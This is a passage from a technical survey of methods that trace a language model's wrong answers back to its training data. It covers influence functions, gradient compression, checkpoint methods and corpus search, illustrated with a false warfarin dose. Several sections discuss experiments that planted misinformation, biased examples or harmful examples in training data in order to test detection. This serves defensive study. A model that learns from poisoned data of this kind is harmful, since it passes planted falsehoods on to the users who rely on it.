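Real models show a similar pattern. Grosse and colleagues scored each passage by how much adding a copy of it would raise the log-probability of the whole output. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight outputs they plotted had a passage that scored above 1. On a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) concludes that the models don't appear to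 be repeating individual training examples. A model could similarly learn a false dose from hundreds of documents that each contribute a little.

### The Hessian in a real model

Language models violate two assumptions of the derivation. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well. H can therefore have directions with zero or negative curvature, where the formula is not valid.

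Grosse and colleagues replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation of the Hessian that never has negative curvature. The damping term λ adds the same amount of curvature in every direction. This slightly changes what the score estimates, which is now the effect of continuing training from the finished model with extra weight on one document, while a penalty keeps the parameters and outputs close to their starting values.

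The damping term λ can affect the ranking. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In the warfarin example, that gives λ = 0.25 and leaves the order unchanged. With λ = 1, the scores are 1.5 for D, 1.35 for C and 1.3 for A and E, so the rivaroxaban text moves ahead of the false forum post. As λ grows further, the ranking approaches the one computed without H.

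Researchers disagree about how much the curvature matters. Wu and colleagues leave it out and cite earlier work in which it barely affected the scores. Grosse and colleagues found that leaving it out made the scores match their reference calculation less closely on every task they tried.

The warfarin example also leaves out that a fine-tuned model is trained in two stages, on different data. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to such models.

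### Why the calculation is expensive

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have 49 billion billion entries. No computer can store that matrix, let alone invert it.

The document gradients are also hard to store and compute. Each has as many entries as the model has parameters. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 25.1 GB for a single example when fine-tuning all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. According to Grosse and colleagues, computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much computation as the pretraining itself.

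The main methods reduce these costs in different ways:

| Method | What it stores | What it approximates or leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Two rotation matrices and a set of curvature values per layer | Links between layers, and some of the structure within each layer | One fit per model, then a gradient for every document scored |
| TRAK | A short random summary of each document's full gradient | Detail lost in the summary | Gradients for every document, often on several trained models |
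| LoGra | A short summary of each document's gradient, layer by layer | Detail lost in the summary | One gradient per document, plus disk space |
| TracIn | Copies of the model saved during training | All curvature | One gradient per document for every saved copy |
| RepT | One short vector per document | Compares vectors instead of estimating the effect of retraining | One forward and backward pass per document |
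| Bidirectional gradient steps | Two altered copies of the model and one curvature value per parameter | Curvature between pairs of parameters | Two passes over the corpus for every wrong answer |

### EK-FAC

Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) treats the network's layers as independent, so each layer has its own smaller curvature matrix. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is the product of the layer's input and the gradient of its output. EK-FAC averages the patterns in the inputs and in the output gradients separately, as if the two were unrelated, which gives two small matrices instead of one much larger one.

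The two matrices define a set of directions in which the curvature is approximately diagonal. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes rotating the gradient into those directions, dividing each entry by its curvature plus damping, and rotating the result back. In the warfarin example, H is already diagonal, so the calculation only requires dividing by 4 and 1. EK-FAC is called "eigenvalue-corrected" because it measures the curvature in each direction from sampled gradients instead of deriving it from the two small matrices.

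For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 50 million, three times the number of weights in the layer. Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation, but developers have to do it only once per model.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. These layers contain most of a model's parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also tracks only MLP layers. In the multi-stage paper's tests, restricting EK-FAC to MLP layers cut the time per comparison from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds but lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. Fitting took a little over an hour either way.

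EK-FAC makes the curvature practical to compute but still needs a gradient for every document. That gradient doesn't depend on the question, so it can be computed once and used to investigate many wrong answers. Grosse and colleagues compressed ∇f·H⁻¹ for each question so that hundreds of questions fit in memory, then computed each document's gradient once and compared it with all of them. The compression caused almost no error. A medical developer could collect a few months of reported errors and trace them in one pass. Grosse and colleagues also tried filtering documents by shared words before scoring them, which takes less computation but misses documents that influence the answer without sharing its vocabulary.

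### Shorter gradients: TRAK and LoGra

TRAK and LoGra multiply each gradient by a random matrix to make it short enough to store. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Influence scores are built from those dot products, so the short vectors can replace the full ones. The curvature matrix for the short vectors is also small enough to invert.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for data attribution, explains that TRAK flattens the whole gradient into one long vector and projects that. LoGra projects the layer's inputs and its output gradients separately, then combines them. To shrink the gradient of the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs from 16.8 million numbers to 4,096, TRAK would use a random matrix with about 69 billion entries if written out in full. LoGra could use two matrices with 262,144 entries each.

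TRAK was designed to average its scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data, which increases the compute it needs. A developer with a large language model will rarely have more than one such model to average over.

The stored vectors can be reused, so after one pass over the corpus, tracing a new error takes only the gradient for that error and many dot products. The vectors still need a lot of storage. If a model had 100 such layers and used two bytes per number, the vectors for 10 million documents would take up about 8 TB. They would also go out of date whenever the developers retrained the model.

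Liu and colleagues' software can reduce computation without changing the scores. It can keep a layer's inputs and output gradients as separate factors instead of building the full gradient. It estimates how much computation each option needs and uses the one that needs less. The factors can also take up less space. For a 512-token document and the same layer, they contain about 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. Very long documents lose both advantages because the factors grow with the number of tokens.

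### Adding up checkpoints: TracIn

TracIn follows the training run instead of analyzing only the finished model. It estimates how much each parameter update from a document changed the answer and adds up the results:

score = −Σ (step size × ∇f·∇L(document))

Developers can't usually save the model after every step, so they compute the sum over a few saved checkpoints. They have to compute each document's gradient again at each checkpoint, so using ten checkpoints takes ten times as much gradient computation as using one.

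When an early document changes the parameters, it also slightly changes the update that every later document produces. TracIn ignores these knock-on effects, which Liu and Yang (2024) write out in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*. Tracking them would require the Hessian at every step. With one checkpoint and a step size of 1, TracIn would give the scores in the last column of the warfarin table, where the rivaroxaban text scores highest.

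TracIn has a practical advantage for medical models because it can show whether pretraining or fine-tuning contributed more to the wrong dose. Developers can make this comparison if they save checkpoints from both stages and calculate a separate sum for each.

### Comparing internal representations: RepT

Li and colleagues' method, RepT, compares what happens inside the model when it processes each training document with what happens when it processes the wrong answer. Each layer of the model produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state. For each document, RepT joins the hidden state of the last prompt token, which summarizes the question, to the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state of the first answer token. The gradient indicates how that hidden state would have to change to make the answer more likely. RepT builds a vector for the wrong answer in the same way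 and ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to it, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

RepT uses a single layer, chosen at the point where the hidden states change most from one layer to the next. If there is no clear point, it uses the last layer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it stored 14 KB per example. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's parameters, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS, a method based on projected gradients, took 140 hours.

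RepT is fast because it skips the derivation behind influence scores. Cosine similarity doesn't estimate what would happen if developers removed a document, so a high RepT score is weaker evidence than a high influence score that the document contributed to the answer. In one experiment, Li and colleagues mixed 900 ordinary examples with 100 that gave the wrong chemical symbol for silver, and RepT ranked the false examples at the top almost perfectly. But the false examples were all about silver and the rest were general instructions, so a method that simply found text about silver would also have done well. The warfarin case is harder because the drug label and the false forum post are about the same drug.

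RepT also requires each document to have a prompt and an answer, as fine-tuning data such as document D does. Developers would have to decide where to split a web page from pretraining into these two parts.

### Reversing the question: bidirectional gradient steps

Because H is symmetric, swapping the document and the wrong answer in the formula doesn't change the score. Developers can therefore nudge the model toward the wrong answer and see how the loss on each document changes. In the warfarin example, the nudge is in the direction H⁻¹∇f = (0.5, 1). A step of 0.01 in that direction lowers the loss on D by 0.03 and raises the loss on B by 0.015. Dividing these changes by −0.01 gives the original scores of 3.0 and −1.5.

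*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called DABGO. The method takes ten gradient steps from the finished model to make the output more likely, then starts again from the same model and takes ten steps to make it less likely. It computes each document's loss under both altered models and ranks the documents by the size of the difference. To limit damage to the model's other knowledge, it scales the steps by a rough curvature estimate with one value per parameter.

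To score the corpus, the method only has to run the two models over the text, without computing or storing a separate gradient for each document. But it has to do this again for each new output, which Berdoz and colleagues call impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. They tested the method on small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of literature.

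Medical developers would also need to keep the sign of the difference in loss. DABGO ranks documents by the absolute difference, so a document that opposes the output can rank as high as one that supports it. In the warfarin example, the drug label and the rivaroxaban text would tie at 1.5, and keeping the sign would separate them without extra computation. Developers could also take the steps on the margin instead of on the wrong answer alone, to reduce the effect of wording.

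### How large the runs have been

Recent software can handle larger models than the ones in the 2023 study, but a test on a large model may search only a small amount of text. To measure speed and memory use, Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC and two other methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters, using four Nvidia H200 data-center GPUs. Each run scored 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens.

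Grosse and colleagues used models of up to 52 billion parameters. For most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million passages of equal length, about 5 billion tokens in total. This was only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and they think they probably missed some passages with more influence than the ones they found.

Fine-tuning data are much easier to score. Li and colleagues ran RepT on a 70-billion-parameter model with 5,000 fine-tuning examples in about five hours. They had fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A developer with a few thousand medical questions and answers could realistically score all of them.

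### Documents with large gradients

Some documents rank high for almost any question. Liu and Yang found this when they used existing influence functions to trace leaked personal information. The functions repeatedly returned training examples that contained tokens with very large gradients, but retraining models without these examples sometimes had no effect.

Length can cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues observed that shorter answers tend to have larger gradients when the loss is an average over tokens. A fine-tuning answer of just "20 mg" might outrank a long article with the same mistake partly because it is short.

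One remedy, RelatIF, divides each score by the length of H⁻¹∇L, the total shift in parameters that the document causes. In the warfarin ranking, A and E now tie for first at 1.79, C follows at 1.34, and D falls to 1.0. D moves the parameters a long way, but a smaller share of that movement goes toward the wrong answer.

The original score estimates how much the answer would change without the document, which a developer needs to know to fix the error. The normalized score indicates how specific the document's effect is to this answer, which may be more helpful for understanding the error. Liu and Yang found that RelatIF wasn't enough for their task because a few tokens could still dominate a document, so they normalized each token's gradient instead.

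### Scoring single tokens

A document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so its influence score can be split into a score for each token. These token scores could show reviewers which sentence of a long article to read. In the silver experiment, they highlighted "Na", the false symbol for silver, in the training examples.

Reviewers should still read the surrounding text. Grosse and colleagues point out that the highlight falls one token early, on the token the model uses to predict the next one. If "20" matters in "dose is 20 mg", the highlight will be on "is". A token's gradient also carries information from the rest of the passage, so deleting that token might not have the effect its score suggests. They also found it hard to learn much from the sign of an individual token's score.

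Averaging scores over a whole document can also hide a short passage with high token scores. Suppose document A is a 400-token forum post in which ten tokens around the false dose score 2 each and the others average zero. The whole post averages 0.05, which an unrelated document could reach by chance, while its ten highest-scoring tokens average 2.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, examined this dilution by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught the model each one. They also identified a problem with the loss itself. If p is the probability the model gives to a token in a training document, then

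gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

The odds of the token are p / (1 − p). If p is 0.99, the factor 1 − p reduces the token's log-probability gradient to a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. A false dose that the model has memorized can therefore look almost irrelevant. Yu and colleagues remove the factor by using the log-odds gradient for each token.

In one test with a simple gradient product, the usual approach recovered 1% of the right documents. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds instead raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%. On a separate benchmark of real facts, log-odds still helped every method tested, but keeping only the top tokens made little difference, so log-odds is the safer change to adopt.

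Using log-odds departs from the derivation of the influence score, which uses the training loss, −log p. The resulting score can rank documents but no longer estimates what removing one would do. Log-odds also doesn't replace the margin. For a one-token answer, log p(wrong) and the log-odds of the wrong answer have gradients in the same direction, so they rank documents identically. Only a comparison with the right answer, as in the margin, changes that direction.

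Grosse and colleagues treated some highly concentrated scores as suspect, because passages whose influence came from very few tokens often seemed irrelevant to the output. This seems compatible with Yu and colleagues' results, because the cutoff excluded only scores that came almost entirely from one or two tokens, and a false statement about a dose would probably involve several.

### Scoring groups of documents

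Errors often come from many documents at once, as in the experiment with planted vaccine articles. The simplest way to score a group is to add its members' scores. In the warfarin example, A and its copy E have a combined score of 4.0, more than D's 3.0. A developer who merged duplicates before ranking would therefore look at the forum post first.

Scoring documents as a group can also take less computation. Because the formula multiplies each document's gradient by the same quantity, developers can add the gradients first and score the total. Training software already adds gradients across a batch of documents, so scoring a website or a set of answer keys as a unit doesn't require a separate gradient for every page. But documents with opposing scores offset each other. A website that contained both A and B would score only 0.5, and developers might miss its false post.

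Adding scores assumes that documents have independent effects, which duplicates do not. Suppose the model predicts the false dose in A with a probability of 0.9 because it also saw E, so the factor 1 − p is 0.1. Without E, the probability might be 0.5 and the factor 0.5, which would make A's gradient at that token five times as large. Each copy therefore lowers the other's score. Removing both could change the answer by much more than the sum of their scores, even if removing only one would do almost nothing.

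The problem gets worse as more documents repeat a claim. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents that taught each invented fact from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to under 10%. Popular medical myths probably have far more than 50 sources. Grosse and colleagues note that researchers have extended influence functions to groups of training examples, but Berdoz and colleagues still consider attribution to subgroups an open problem.

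## How reliable influence scores are

Researchers check influence scores by retraining models without certain documents, by planting errors and counting how many they can find using the scores, or by comparing the top-ranked documents with text known to state a fact. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Three ways to test a score

Counterfactual retraining is the most direct test of an influence score. Researchers remove a document, retrain the model and compare the change in the model's output with the document's score. They usually do this for many documents and report the Spearman correlation between the scores and the changes. The correlation is 1 if both put the documents in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

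Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the starting values and data order are random, and removing one document often changes the model less than this randomness does. *LoRIF* (2026) averages over 50 pairs of runs to reduce this noise. Testing the removal of just 50 examples from a set of 1,024 short texts took 2,550 training runs. Removing a group of documents at once has a clearer effect but doesn't show which of them was responsible.

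Planting false or mislabeled examples in the training data takes less computation, because researchers can train once and count how many planted examples reach the top of the ranking. This shows whether the ranking would help a reviewer find errors of that kind, but it doesn't prove that a particular planted example caused a particular wrong answer. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones because they often resemble each other.

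Researchers can also test the scores by taking a fact the model has learned and checking whether the top-ranked documents state it. A poor result is hard to interpret, because the scores may be wrong or the model may have relied on text that doesn't state the fact.

### Tracing facts to known sources

*Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) introduced FTRACE, a benchmark for comparing rankings with known sources. It consists of Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts they express, and fill-in-the-blank questions about those facts. For each question, a method had to rank all the true sources together with about 300 other sentences. Some of the other sentences shared words with the question or had the same answer, and the rest were random.

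The team compared two methods that use the language model, TracIn and a comparison of the model's internal representations, with BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that doesn't use the model. BM25 scores a text by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The main measure was 1 divided by the rank of the first true source, averaged over questions, so a method that always ranked the first true source second would score 0.5. BM25 scored 0.78, TracIn 0.53 and the comparison of internal representations 0.51. Combining TracIn with BM25 gave 0.80.

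This was a poor result for TracIn, but FTRACE did not test influence functions that use the Hessian, because they took too much computation at the time. The main comparison also used a model that had not been trained on the benchmark's own examples, although its pretraining data included Wikipedia. When the team fine-tuned the model on those examples, the score of a simpler version of TracIn fell from about 0.47 to 0.29. They suspected the cause was saturation, in which the gradient for a fact almost vanishes once the model has learned it well.

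*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model and 19.6 million candidate sentences. TRAK's score fell from 0.40 with a few hundred candidates to 0.001 with the full set. The paper's own method, TrackStar, combines shortened gradients with a curvature correction and scales every gradient to the same length.

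They also measured influence more directly by training the finished model for one more step on a top-ranked sentence and recording how much the probability of the answer rose.

| Sentences tested | Facts with a true source in the top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 from BM25 | 77% | 0.41 points |
| Top 10 from TrackStar | 50% | 0.90 points |
| The known sources | All | 0.52 points |

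BM25 was better at finding statements of the fact, and TrackStar was better at finding text that affected the model's predictions. The same pattern appeared in a search of all 365 million passages of the model's pretraining corpus. The one-step test somewhat favors TrackStar, because methods like it calculate a product of gradients that roughly equals the effect of a small training step. The test also measures the effect of adding a document, while a developer usually wants to know how the model would behave without it.

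Chang and colleagues then traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar returned a passage that supported the answer, but many of these answers were acceptable. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor when the benchmark expected "comedian". Far more passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was often guessing from partial information. A developer who traces a wrong dose should expect many passages that mention the drug or the number without containing the error.

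The newest test, from November 2026, combines known sources with retraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mention only one part, unless that name was very common. By their figures, models trained without these sentences still got right about 60% of the facts the full model learned. The filter may have missed some sentences, but the models could also have guessed or inferred many of these facts from other text.

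For the facts that did disappear, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. The highest share for a model trained on a different corpus was 35%. These figures are low even though retraining had shown that the removed sentences mattered. With K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia contained only one of the two names. Some of those may have contributed by making that name more probable in general.

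### Flipped labels in digits and chest X-rays

The clearest medical test of influence scores uses images. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) planted wrong labels in two collections. They took the 4s and 9s from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and relabeled 20% of the 9s as 4s. They also took scans labeled for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) from CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, and changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. They then trained a classifier on each set and looked for the training images that most increased its loss on images it misclassified.

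All ten of the most harmful training images for one misclassified digit had flipped labels, compared with only three of ten for one misclassified X-ray. The team flipped only positive labels, and the two classes were fairly balanced, so roughly 10% of all the X-rays had a flipped label. Ten X-rays picked at random would include three or more flipped labels about 7% of the time, so the ranking was probably better than chance, but one scan is weak evidence. Across all the misclassified scans, flipped labels tended to have higher scores than correct ones, but the scores of the two groups overlapped much more than in the digit test.

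This overlap adds to reviewers' workload. In the digit test, one cutoff caught almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.4% of the others, or about 1,070 wrong labels and 40 correct ones. A reviewer would have to check about 104 images to find 100 errors. If three in ten flagged X-rays were mislabeled, a radiologist would have to read about 333 scans to find 100 errors, and each scan takes longer to judge than a handwritten digit. Errors would probably become rarer further down the list, so the radiologist would also have trouble deciding when to stop.

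Some of the other harmful scans had unusual patterns or artifacts, so they may have been worth checking for other reasons. The team computed the Hessian only for the last layer of an 11-million-parameter network, so a better calculation might also improve the X-ray results.

### Large gradients and irrelevant documents

When Chang and colleagues searched the full pretraining corpus without correcting for large gradients, the top passages were often long and irrelevant, and only 1.5% of facts had a supporting passage in the top ten. Scaling the gradients to the same magnitude raised that share to 39%.

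That correction also moves sentence fragments up the ranking. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia test, 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." A fragment contains little besides the name, so after scaling, the name accounts for most of its gradient. In a medical corpus, headings and lists of drug names could rank high for the same reason. Developers could filter out very short texts, but they might lose short answer keys like document D in the warfarin example.

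Scaling doesn't remove all the noise either. For the correct answer that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, TrackStar's top-ranked passage was an announcement for a comics podcast.

### Training randomness

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on handwritten digits, changing only the order of two images. One image had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second. A developer who flags documents after one training run could therefore get a different list from another run.

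Their method, f-INE, tests whether a document's effect stands out from this randomness. At many points during training, it compares the gradient for the test question with the gradients of a random batch that includes the suspect document, and again with those of a batch that doesn't. This produces two sets of similarity values. The method looks for the cutoff that best separates them:

influence = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

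Here α is the share of values from batches with the document that fall on the wrong side of the cutoff, and β is the same share for batches without it. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations. The influence is about 2 if 16% of each set falls on the wrong side, and 0 if half of each set does.

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned on data that included 50 planted examples biased against Joe Biden. The top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS, which averages the similarities. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between training runs. But a reviewer who read the top-ranked fifth of the dataset would still have missed more than a third of the planted examples. f-INE also needs many checkpoints (100 in this experiment), which developers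 may not have saved.

Randomness also affects the retraining that researchers use to judge the scores. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports correlations close to zero when a small network was retrained with one example removed at a time, but the predicted shifts appeared after averaging over a very large number of runs. A near-zero correlation in one retraining run is therefore weak evidence against a score. This is only partly reassuring for developers, because they release one model, and an average over many runs may not describe it well.

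### Duplicates that hide each other's effect

A leave-one-out test removes only the information that no other document contains, which *Integrated Influence* (2025) describes as a bias. If document A's copy E stayed in the corpus, even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing A would be close to zero.

Adding up the two scores underestimates the effect of removing both documents. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term. Let f be the model's loss on the wrong answer and δ the total shift in its parameters when the group is removed:

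change in f = ∇f·δ + ½ δ·H_f δ

H_f is the curvature of f itself. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second grows faster when the documents push the model in the same direction. Suppose the terms are 0.020 and 0.005 when only A is removed, so the loss on the wrong answer rises by 0.025. Removing both A and E doubles δ, which doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The estimate is then 0.060, more than twice the effect of removing A alone.

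On small classifiers, this estimate matched the results of retraining without the group much better than the plain sum did. Heo and colleagues also used the method to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat earlier selection methods on five of seven tasks. The fine-tuning result doesn't show how well the method predicts the effect of deleting documents from a language model's training data.

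The second term also can't restore gradients that have almost vanished because the model has memorized the claim. The log-odds change from Yu and colleagues addresses this. On FTRACE's data, it improved retraining test results for all three methods they tried, by up to 4.9 times. The choice of method also matters. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%, a much smaller drop than TRAK's.

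### Incomplete training

Methods that follow the training run step by step, such as TracIn, don't assume that training has reached a minimum. But Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing methods of this type assume plain gradient steps. Most developers now train with AdamW instead, which also takes earlier gradients into account and adjusts the step size for each parameter.

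Deng and colleagues rewrote the influence calculation for AdamW and compared its scores with the results of runs in which they left one example out of a single training step. For Llama 3.2-1B, the rewrite raised the Spearman correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate (the basic step size), but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate they tried. For GPT-2, the best correlation was 0.84.

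The remaining errors build up with every later training step, so scores are least reliable for documents the model saw early in a long run. In the warfarin example, developers could trust the score for D, the fine-tuning answer key, more than the score for the forum post from pretraining.

### Do influence functions work on large language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work. In one of their three tests, they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters on a mixture of harmless examples and 20 harmful ones, then used influence methods to trace the models' harmful answers back to the training data. When half of the examples were harmful, the methods ranked a harmful one as the most influential in 82–95% of cases. When about 8% were harmful, accuracy fell to 0.1–7%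 for Llama and 10–21% for Mistral. A simpler method, comparing the model's internal representations, was at least 96% accurate.

They offer three explanations. First, approximating the Hessian introduces errors. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, most directions have almost no curvature, so the damping term dominates and the inverse mostly just multiplies everything by a constant. Second, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradients are unstable. The third and most basic explanation is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama's parameters by the same distance, but only the harmfully fine-tuned model complied with most harmful requests.

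The third objection is weaker than it looks, because it considers how far the parameters move but not in which direction. An influence score multiplies the parameter shift by the gradient of the output, so two shifts of equal length can have very different scores. How well internal representations work may also depend on the task. They may have succeeded with harmful requests because those requests resemble each other, whereas a similar comparison did poorly throughout Yu and colleagues' tests with invented facts.

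Li and colleagues tested two approximations of the Hessian, DataInf and LiSSA, but not EK-FAC. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that more accurate curvature generally brought scores closer to the results of retraining, although the gains shrank near convergence. Sindlinger and colleagues compared how well three methods found the sentences that models needed to learn four points of grammar. K-FAC did best on all four, and plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest. But while up to 86% of K-FAC's top sentences contained the right construction for phrases like "there are few cars", only about 30% did for reflexives like "hurt himself". BM25 found the reflexives every time.

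*From Reweighting to Rewriting* provides stronger evidence for the skeptics. It used EK-FAC to score fine-tuning examples by their influence on how often a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. It then selected 2.5% of the data by score, deleted those examples or doubled their weight, and retrained four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The changes had inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably work better than the same changes to random examples.

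Rewriting the responses in the selected examples worked much better than deleting the examples. Replacing the responses with refusals made the model decline to answer more often, and replacing them with answers made it decline less often. Both effects were larger than from rewriting random examples. The scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they had not predicted the effects of deletion.

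Influence functions seem to provide real information about large language models, but not enough to identify the cause of an error on their own. Developers can reasonably use the scores to decide which documents a person should read first, but not as the only reason to delete a high-scoring document or rule out a low-scoring one.

### Tests on medical text

There seems to be very little published evidence on influence scores for medical text models. The closest example is *Hippocrates* (2024), an open-source project for building medical language models, which applied DataInf to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. To save computation, *Hippocrates* scored only 1,000 training questions, chosen because their wording resembled that of the test questions.

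One test question illustrates the result. The training question with the most influence shared medical terms with it, and the one with the least influence shared none. A simple text search could have produced the same contrast. The example involves no retraining or planted errors, so it can't show whether the score identified a cause.

The models that Alber and colleagues trained on planted medical misinformation would allow a better test, because the team knows which articles were false. Researchers could trace the models' harmful statements and count how many planted articles rank at the top. They could then remove the top-ranked articles, retrain the models and see whether the harmful statements disappear.

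## Searching the training corpus for text that matches the answer

Developers can also search the training corpus for text that matches the wrong answer. The search needs no gradients, so it can cover trillions of tokens in seconds, while influence methods usually cover only a sample of the pretraining data. But a match is only supporting evidence, because the model may have learned the words elsewhere or put them together itself.

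### How a suffix array finds a phrase

Reading an entire corpus for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Suppose the whole corpus is "usual dose 20 mg usual dose 5 mg". With numbers before letters, the suffix array is:

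| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 mg usual dose 5 mg |
| 2 | 7 | 5 mg |
| 3 | 2 | dose 20 mg usual dose 5 mg |
| 4 | 6 | dose 5 mg |
| 5 | 8 | mg |
| 6 | 4 | mg usual dose 5 mg |
| 7 | 1 | usual dose 20 mg usual dose 5 mg |
| 8 | 5 | usual dose 5 mg |

All occurrences of a phrase are in neighboring rows. To find "usual dose", the program checks the middle of the list, keeps the half that the phrase belongs in, and repeats until it reaches rows 7 and 8. The phrase occurs twice, at words 1 and 5. Each step halves the list, so searching a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 steps.

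Infini-gram uses the same principle but sorts by the tokens' numeric codes instead of alphabetically. Its index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 10 TB for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The team built that index in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting a phrase then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The team also opened a public search page for several corpora, including The Pile, so outsiders could look up a false medical phrase in the dataset that Alber and colleagues used for their poisoning experiment.

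### From a phrase to a whole answer

OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in April 2025, uses this index to search for every part of a model's answer at once (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). For each token, the program looks up the text from that token to the end of the answer. The corpus rarely contains all of that text, so the program finds where it would belong in the sorted list and checks how many of its opening words the neighboring rows share. In the example above, "usual dose 20 tablets" would belong between rows 7 and 8. Row 7 shares its first three words and row 8 shares two, so the longest match is "usual dose 20". The program discards matches that lie inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.

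Most of the remaining spans are ordinary phrases, so the program keeps only the most distinctive ones. It computes

span probability = frequency of token 1 × frequency of token 2 × …

using each token's frequency in the training data, and keeps the spans with the lowest values. Five common tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give 10⁻¹⁰. Three rare tokens that each make up 0.001% give 10⁻¹⁵, so the program prefers the shorter span. When the researchers ranked spans by length instead, the share of relevant documents in first place was 57%, compared with 64% for this method.

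The number of spans kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, that is 23 spans. For an answer of 20 tokens or fewer, it is only one, which is a problem for short medical answers such as a dose.

For each span, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if more match. It merges overlapping spans and combines excerpts from the same document. Then it ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the query. A developer who wants to correct every copy of a false claim would have to query the index directly, because OLMoTrace may not retrieve them all.

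The training data of Olmo 2 32B, one of the models that OLMoTrace supports, contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In tests on 98 conversations, OLMoTrace took an average of 4.46 seconds to find matching spans and retrieve the documents, without a GPU. GPT-4o rated 63% of the first-ranked documents as relevant. But a document only had to be on the right topic to be rated relevant, so a page that gave the correct dose of warfarin would have counted as relevant to an answer that gave the wrong dose.

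### The false knowledge cutoff

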